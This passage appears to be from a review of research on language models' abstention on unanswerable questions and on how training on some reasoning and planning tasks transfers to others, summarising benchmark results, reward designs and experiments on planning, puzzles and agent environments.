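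The models often seem to detect that a question is unanswerable but answer it anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues found that doubt appeared more often in reasoning traces than in final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but do not state this in their answers. Telling models in advance when to abstain helped both kinds of model in AbstentionBench.

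Golsefid's tests included such an instruction. The prompt told models not to invent an answer if a question lacked information or had a false or impossible premise. The table shows how often they recognised the problem:

| Problem with the question | Recognised by the four models |
|---|---|
| Missing information | 92–95% |
| Invented evidence | 78–90% |
| A value nobody can know yet | 36–74% |
| An invented person or thing | 33–67% |
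| Impossible premise | 7–8%; Phi-4-mini 47% |

o4-mini did no better on impossible premises than GPT-4o mini. These models usually did the arithmetic and gave a number, as if Mara had −6 pencils left. o1-preview had similarly written full plans for more than half of a set of planning problems with impossible goals. A school problem about an impossible or fictional situation can still have a definite arithmetic answer, which may be why the models gave one, but the prompt had explicitly told them not to. Phi-4-mini's higher score doesn't necessarily reflect better judgement. None of the questions with this prompt were answerable, so a model that objected to everything would have scored 100%.

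### Training models to abstain

A clear instruction wasn't enough for the smaller reasoning models in a recent study, though the high scores for missing information suggest that it can largely solve that problem. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (September 2026), Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues tested models from six families, with 4 to 32 billion weights, on questions from AbstentionBench and school problems with one necessary number removed. Although the prompt said that information might be missing, every reasoning model was worse at abstaining than at answering, while the reverse was true for versions of the same models without reasoning training. This contrast is partly because reasoning training makes models better at answering.

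The researchers also tested people on 24 of the questions. The 83 participants included in the analysis identified unanswerable questions more reliably than the models did, and spent about as long on them as on answerable ones. The models tended to write longer traces when a question had no answer, even though they usually mentioned the missing information within the first quarter of the trace.

Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore trained four reasoning models with a reward that discourages reasoning after that point. If a trace has $n$ sentences and first mentions missing information in sentence $k$, the reward is

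$$r = 0.5 + 0.5\,c - 0.5\,\frac{n-k}{n},$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer or a justified abstention and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model notices in sentence 10 that the size of Mara's boxes is missing. If it continues to sentence 40 and then abstains, it earns 0.625. If it stops at sentence 12, it earns about 0.92. If it continues to sentence 40 and guesses, it earns only 0.125. A model could also raise its reward by mentioning the missing information later, but the trained models generally mentioned it no later than before.

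The training improved abstention by 14.7% on average and shortened traces by 44%, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 points. A simpler reward, which counted only whether the model answered or abstained correctly, also improved abstention and lowered accuracy by about 2 points. The improvement may therefore come mainly from including unanswerable questions, which made up about 60% of the training examples. These models had only 4 to 8 billion weights. Their training and test questions came from the same collections, so the models may have learned to recognise these particular kinds of unanswerable question.

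## What training on some tasks does for other tasks

When a commercial model fails on an unusual problem, outsiders usually can't tell how far the problem was from its training data. Researchers can control for this by training a model on data they have chosen and testing it on problems that differ from that data in a known way. Small models trained like this usually solve new instances of a familiar task. They sometimes solve problems that combine skills they were trained on in new ways, do worse as problems get longer, and rarely switch to a method that their training didn't reward. Most of these models have fewer than 10 billion weights and were trained on narrow data, so the results explain why small models are brittle better than they predict how the largest ones will behave.

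### Ten familiar planning domains and two new ones

In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B to write plans, using 40,000 examples from ten PDDL domains, including Blocksworld and the elevator domain Miconic. A conventional planner produced each plan, and VAL confirmed that it was valid. Given the domain and problem, the model learned to imitate the plan without a reasoning trace.

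After three passes through the data, the model solved 82.9% of 1,000 new problems from the same ten domains. It solved none of the 500 problems from two other domains, Rover and Briefcase. Each of these two domains had 250 problems, so the true success rate in each is very probably below 1.2%. At that rate, the model would solve at least one of 250 problems 95% of the time.

The failed plans were mostly correct PDDL and contained few impossible actions, but they looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal. The model had apparently learned to tell from an action's preconditions whether it is allowed, but not to judge whether it is useful when the domain is unfamiliar.

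Belcamino and colleagues then changed the training in three ways. They replaced all names with arbitrary symbols, different in every problem. They also removed the step numbers and brackets from the plans, which left the actions themselves unchanged. Finally, they used GRPO to reward plans that VAL accepted, whether or not these matched the planner's:

| Training | Ten familiar domains | Blocksworld | Maintenance | Parking | Satellite | Two new domains |
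|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary plans | 82.9% | 90% | 98% | 56% | 16% | 0% |
| Arbitrary names | 71.4% | 100% | 0% | 45% | 13% | 0% |
| No step numbers or brackets | 72.2% | 4% | 99% | 62% | 16% | 0% |
| Reward for valid plans | 78.1% | 92% | 98% | 14% | 34% | 0% |

The researchers take the drops as a sign that the model depends on surface form. Some of the swings may just reflect unstable training, since each row is a single run and the ordinary model's Blocksworld score went from 96% to 50% to 90% over its three passes.

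The reward for valid plans was 1 if the plan reached the goal, 0.1 if it broke no rule but missed the goal, and −0.1 if it included an impossible action. Training with this reward started from a model already trained for one pass on the shortened plans, because the original model almost never earned a reward. It raised the score on familiar domains from 51.9% to about 80% within half a pass, but did not improve the score on new ones. All the rewards came from the ten familiar domains, so a strategy that worked only there earned as much as one that would work anywhere. The result doesn't show whether the training failed to build a general planning ability or displaced one the model already had.

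### Two operations on strings of letters

A pretrained model is trained on so much text that even a controlled test may resemble something in it. To avoid this, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained models from scratch on artificial problems built from two operations. One replaces every letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, and the other moves the first letter to the end. Each problem requires both operations or one of them twice, and the model writes the intermediate string before the answer. For example, replacing and then moving turns APPLE into NCCYR and then CCYRN.

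| Combinations in training | Combination in the test | Trace and answer both correct |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in the test | Same as in training | 100% |
| Replace twice; replace and move, in either order | Move twice | 0.01% |
| Replace twice | Replace and move | 0% |
| Replace twice | Move twice | 0% |

In the second row, the model had practised both operations and only needed to use one of them twice. It got the intermediate string right every time but almost never reached the right answer, apparently because it then applied the operation that usually came next in training.

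The opposite also happened when a model that had practised only replacing and then moving was asked to move first and then replace. Every answer was right even though every trace was wrong, so checking only the answers would have suggested perfect transfer. The order of these two operations doesn't affect the result (APPLE also becomes CCYRN by way of PPLEA), so the model could use the familiar order and still get the right string.

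Other small changes hurt performance similarly. Models trained on strings of four letters failed on strings of three or five, and tended to add or drop letters to get back to four. They could carry out one, two or three operations in a row only if the training had included that number. Inserting a random token into the question hurt performance more than deleting or replacing one, especially among the letters or the names of the operations.

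However, when Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on data in which about 3 in 20,000 examples showed the missing combination, the model learned it quickly. The failure therefore came from a gap in the data, not from a fixed limit of the network.

The paper also offers a theorem to explain the results. With high probability,

$$R_{\text{test}} \le R_{\text{train}} + 2B\Delta + \text{a term that shrinks with more data},$$

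where $R$ is the average error, $B$ is the largest possible error on one problem, and $\Delta$ measures how much the test distribution differs from the training distribution, from 0 to 1. If no test problem could occur in training, as with a new combination, then $\Delta = 1$ and the right-hand side is at least $2B$, twice the worst error possible. The theorem then allows anything from complete failure to perfect transfer, so the argument rests on the experiments.

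### New maps and longer routes

Finding the shortest route on a map is a good test of transfer because every stretch of a shortest route is itself the shortest route between its two ends. A model that can find short routes can therefore, in principle, combine them into long ones. Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, found that models transferred well to maps they had never seen but consistently failed when routes were longer than in training. They attribute this failure to what they call recursive instability. Reinforcement learning made training more stable but didn't extend what the models could do, which depended on how much the training data covered. Extra computation at test time raised scores but didn't fix the failure on longer routes.

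In other tasks, performance falls more gradually. In Countdown, a number puzzle, the player combines $n$ given numbers with the four basic operations to reach a target, using each number once. From 4, 3, 2 and 2, for example, one can make 16 as $2 \times 2 \times 3 + 4$. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on puzzles with three or four numbers. This table shows how often at least one of 32 attempts was correct:

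| Model size | 3 numbers (trained) | 4 numbers (trained) | 5 numbers (new) | 6 numbers (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 100% | 94% | 68% | 41% |
| 3 billion | 100% | 95% | 68% | 45% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 98% | 75% | 45% |

The models applied some of what they learned to longer puzzles, but one success in 32 attempts is a generous standard for showing this. The smallest model soon produced most kinds of five-number solution at least once, but took much longer to use them reliably.

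In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues show how much the effect of training depends on the task. They generated mathematics problems from 40 templates with adjustable difficulty and trained Qwen2.5-7B on the two easiest levels. On logic puzzles about who lives in which house, accuracy rose from 30% to 91% at the trained levels and reached 83% on harder puzzles. In geometry, accuracy rose by 31 points at the trained levels and by 8 on harder problems. On finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, accuracy at the fifth level stayed at 3% even when the training included levels one to four.

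### New combinations of known skills

Longer puzzles usually also require new combinations of steps, so the two kinds of shift are easy to confuse. Park and colleagues separated them by keeping the size of the Countdown puzzles fixed. They removed every training puzzle built on the pattern $A/B + C$, including its four-number extensions. The smallest model learned to use these patterns anyway, first with three numbers and then with four. Before training, it could already write such expressions but very rarely used them for the puzzles they would solve. It therefore learned when to use the patterns without ever being rewarded for them.

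The shape of a solution made a large difference to accuracy. For example, the solution for making 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8 is $8 / (3 - 8/3)$, and someone writing it from left to right has to commit to "8 divided by" before working out the three-number expression that follows. When the smallest model used a pattern that divides one number by an expression of three, it was right 61% of the time. It was right 77% of the time when the three-number expression came first, and 88% when both sides had two numbers. The gaps were smaller for the largest model, which was right 80%, 83% and 91% of the time in the same three cases.

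Park and colleagues argue that this need to look ahead is a basic obstacle to combining skills. Supervised fine-tuning on the same puzzles produced a different order of difficulty, so the puzzles alone don't determine the order. They also found a hint of the effect in Goedel-Prover-V2, a 32-billion-parameter model that writes Lean proofs. Proofs with the heavier part last made up 35% of the examples it had learned to imitate, but only 29% of the proofs it wrote after reinforcement learning. The comparison is indirect because it uses those examples in place of proofs the model itself wrote before reinforcement learning.

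Some combinations transfer even better. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, had Qwen3-4B write programs that calculate where a bouncing ball will be at a given time. The 6,000 training problems each added one complication, such as gravity, a moving container or a rotating one. Afterwards the model solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined two complications, such as a moving container with gravity, compared with almost none before. On harder versions of the single complications, it did less well as the difficulty rose:

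| Difficulty | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|
| Basic (as in training) | 70–85% |
| Easy | 50–75% |
| Medium | 15–50% |
| Hard | Under 10% |

In OMEGA, which shares several authors with the bouncing-ball study, separately trained skills combined far less well than in that study. Reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills often improved each one a great deal. Accuracy on rotated polygons, for instance, rose from 13% to 69%. But problems that needed two of the trained skills together typically improved by less than 6 points. Another set of experiments in the paper gives gains of 7.5 to 15 points for the original pairs of skills, and much smaller gains or losses when a less closely related skill replaced one of them.

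The later paper attributes the difference to how the skills must be combined. A program can handle gravity in one place and a moving container in another, so the model mainly has to put both pieces in the same program. The set of mathematical problems, by contrast, was designed to exclude any that a model could solve by using one skill and then the other. This explanation is plausible, but the two studies can't confirm it because they also used different starting models and different amounts of training data.

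### Methods that training didn't reward

Some problems look like the training problems but need a different approach. One of OMEGA's training tasks is to count the five-letter words that can be formed from three Cs, two As and two Ts. Listing the cases by the number of Cs works well. In the test version, words of length $n$ are formed from three different letters, each available $n - 1$ times. The list of cases now grows with $n$, so it is easier to subtract the impossible words from the total. Three letters in $n$ positions make $3^n$ words, and only the three that repeat one letter $n$ times are impossible, so the answer is $3^n - 3$.

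After training on the ordinary versions, Qwen2.5-7B often solved none of the problems that needed a new approach. In one case, training raised accuracy on ordinary questions about the rank of a matrix by 56 points but lowered it on unusual ones from 70% to 40%. The bouncing-ball model's accuracy also stayed near zero when the ball started in a special position that made its path repeat exactly.

In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a milder change. They trained Qwen3-4B to build search trees and graphs from single numbers, then tested it on points in two dimensions and on the same tasks in story form, with patients booking appointments or spaceships travelling through tunnels. The gains were modest. Training directly on the two-dimensional tasks helped much more, so the model could learn the missing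 skills but didn't acquire them from the simpler tasks.

This finding is about transfer. Reinforcement learning can still teach a model a new method, as Sun and colleagues showed with a puzzle based on the 2010 computer game Manufactoria. The player uses a few simple parts to build a machine that accepts some strings of colours and rejects others. The researchers invented the notation and the puzzles, so neither could have appeared in the model's training data. Qwen3-4B solved none of the puzzles in one family, with 128 attempts at each.

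Ordinary GRPO made no progress because every attempt failed, so the researchers first gave credit for each test that a machine passed. Suppose four attempts pass 30%, 10%, 0% and 0% of the tests. Their mean reward is 0.1 and the standard deviation is about 0.12, so the advantages are about 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82, and the model can learn even though no attempt is correct. This reward alone soon stopped helping. After the researchers switched back to rewarding only complete solutions, the model's success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then suddenly climbed to nearly 100%, a kind of late jump known as "grokking".

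The result bears on the dispute about whether RLVR can take a model beyond what its base model finds in many attempts. Here it clearly did when the limit was 128 attempts, but the starting model may still have had a tiny chance of success. Training uses 768 attempts per step, or about 346,000 over 450 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance per attempt would yield about 35 successes to reinforce.

The recipe failed on a harder family of puzzles, where the success rate stayed at zero even with partial credit. Practice on related puzzles could replace the partial credit, but only if they were the right kind. The target puzzles asked for machines that detect a certain sequence of colours. Practice on other pattern-matching puzzles led to almost complete success, while practice on equally difficult puzzles about comparing numbers didn't help.

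### Practising the parts or the whole

A developer who wants a model to carry out long tasks can train it on single steps, which are easier to check, or on whole tasks. He et al. compared the two by training one copy of a model only on single operations and another only on sequences of operations. In one of their single-operation tasks, the model inserts a 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. In the sequence version, it then also deletes the item at position 0, inserts a 5 at position 1, and has to report the final list, [2, 5, 4, 3].

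Training on single operations improved performance on those operations but helped little with sequences, while training on sequences improved both. The contrast was greatest for segment trees, where the model repeatedly splits a list, works on the parts and merges the results. Both copies of the model were close to perfect on the single operations for this structure, but the copy trained only on those soon fell to near zero on the whole task.

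Both copies were trained for the same number of steps, but a sequence contains several operations, so the copy trained on sequences also got more practice at each operation. The extra practice can't explain the segment-tree result, because more practice at the single operations could hardly have helped there.

He and colleagues explain the asymmetry with a bound. If a model makes errors at rate $\epsilon$ on single operations as they appear in training, its chance of failing a sequence of operations is at most $C\epsilon$. The factor $C$ is normally at least the number of steps, and it grows if the sequence leads to situations that are rare in the training data. With an error rate of 1% and 20 steps, the chance of failure is at most 20% if every situation is as common in training as in the sequences. If one situation is ten times rarer in training, $C$ rises to 200 and the bound becomes 200%,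 which guarantees nothing. Long sequences do produce unusual situations, such as having to use a result from many steps earlier.

Separate practice can still be a good preparation. Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, invented thousands of biographies and asked questions such as what job the business partner of a newspaper's chief editor has. The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, had to find part of the answer in the prompt and remember the rest from training. The researchers fine-tuned one copy on the two skills separately and another on questions that combined them, then tested both on combined questions:

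| Fine-tuned on | Familiar chains of relations | New chains of familiar relations | Chains with a relation new to the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two skills separately | 35.2% | 28.2% | 24.1% |
| Combined questions | 90.3% | 76.3% | 18.4% |

The copy trained on combined questions had learned the familiar chains well but did worst where it couldn't rely on them. Cheng and colleagues then trained several copies with reinforcement learning on the same 12,800 combined questions. The copy that had learned both skills separately nearly doubled its accuracy in all three columns. Copies that had learned only one of the skills improved much less, and those that had started with a small number of combined questions gained very little. More fine-tuning on the same questions instead of reinforcement learning gave the best scores on familiar chains but less than half the accuracy on new relations.

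In both studies, practice on separate skills was not enough and reinforcement learning on combined tasks made the difference, so the results conflict less than they may seem to. Cheng and colleagues add that this reinforcement learning works best in a model that already has all the separate skills. With such a model, the advantage from reinforcement learning persisted even when the version without it got 512 attempts, unlike in most of the pass@k comparisons on mathematics.

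He and colleagues repeated their comparison using requests that require a model to call one or several software functions. Training on requests with several calls again helped with both kinds, but training on single calls did not carry over well to requests with several. This was a pilot study with 300 training examples per group, but of these experiments it is the closest to the work that companies train models to do.

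### Which environments to train in

Training in one environment can also make a model worse in others. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B in one of four environments at a time and tested it in the other three. Two of the environments, Sokoban and the simulated household AlfWorld, have been used elsewhere to test planning. The other two are WebShop, where the model searches an online shop for a suitable product, and SciWorld, where it runs experiments in a simulated laboratory.

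| Training environment | Information in each observation | Planning difficulty | Performance in other environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | High | Low | Medium |
| Sokoban | High | High | High |
| AlfWorld | Low | Medium | Low |
| SciWorld | Medium | High | High |

Similarity between tasks mattered less than one might expect. SciWorld resembles a harder AlfWorld, with rooms, objects and similar commands, but training on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle on a grid, prepared the model for SciWorld better than training on AlfWorld did. Liu and colleagues conclude that transfer depends on how much information the model has to sort through and how hard the planning is.

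Four environments are too few to establish this by comparison alone, because they differ in many other ways. The researchers tested the first factor directly by adding a few irrelevant details to the observations during training, without changing the task. Performance in other environments consistently improved. A model trained to ignore distractions in one environment may be better at picking out what matters in another. Adding such details is also easy in almost any training environment.

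Having the model reason step by step during training helped preserve its abilities elsewhere, though it did not always improve its score in the training environment. A round of supervised fine-tuning beforehand protected against later losses in the environments it covered, but performance dropped significantly in those it left out.

### When writing out the steps helps

Reasoning traces help with only some kinds of distribution shift. *Boule or Baguette?* (William Tong and Ege Çakar, Kempner Institute, November 2026) compares models that write a trace with models that answer directly, on a dataset of more than 23 million logical statements. Traces helped on tasks with many varied problems that each took only a few steps. Models that answered directly did better, by as much as 50 percentage points, when a task had little variety but each problem needed a long chain of steps.

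Tong and Çakar suggest that writing out steps helps a model generalise across different problems, but that a long trace dilutes the information needed for the answer. Guo, Wu and Yiu give a similar explanation for the growing error rates in long puzzles. But in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, writing out the steps helped with long tasks. The effect of a trace may therefore depend on whether the task is uniform enough for a model to learn a shortcut that skips the steps.

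### From small models to the largest ones

The models trained in these experiments were all smaller than those that leading companies use. Zhao and colleagues found similar failures when they repeated their experiments with Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-14B, and they argue that the difference between training and test data matters more than size. In the Countdown study, a model with almost five times as many weights did only slightly better on longer puzzles. But the larger models in both studies had the same narrow training as the small ones. The comparisons therefore show that size alone does little to make up for narrow data, but they don't show what much broader data would do.

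Breadth of training probably matters. Belcamino and colleagues write that ten domains may be too few, and that an ability to plan in new ones may emerge only with far more variety. A model trained on ten domains can do well by learning a separate set of habits for each, which becomes less practical with thousands. They also cite work by Redhardt and others in which models learned to handle unseen combinations as data and model size grew, provided that the training covered enough of the possibilities. And since a handful of examples can repair a gap, a company that trains on very many tasks will have closed many gaps without knowing they existed.

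Frontier models' performance supports this. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about three quarters of the obfuscated planning tasks in domains it never recognised, and the best models now win nearly all of ARC-AGI-3's private games. A model that had learned only domain-specific habits could not do this unless its training had included something very similar.

The effect of length seems more likely to carry over, because it also appears in larger models. GPT-5 was the best of four models that Sun and colleagues tested on the bouncing-ball problems in 2025, but on problems with several balls its accuracy fell from about 80% at the basic level to about 10% at medium difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol likewise lost most of its accuracy in Sokoban as the number of boxes rose from two to four.

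The near-zero scores on new methods are the weakest basis for predictions about frontier models. They come from models with 4 and 7 billion parameters that trained on at most a few thousand problems. Training in the bouncing-ball experiment lasted 300 steps, but in the Manufactoria experiment the model scored below 1% for more than 300 steps before it found the solution.
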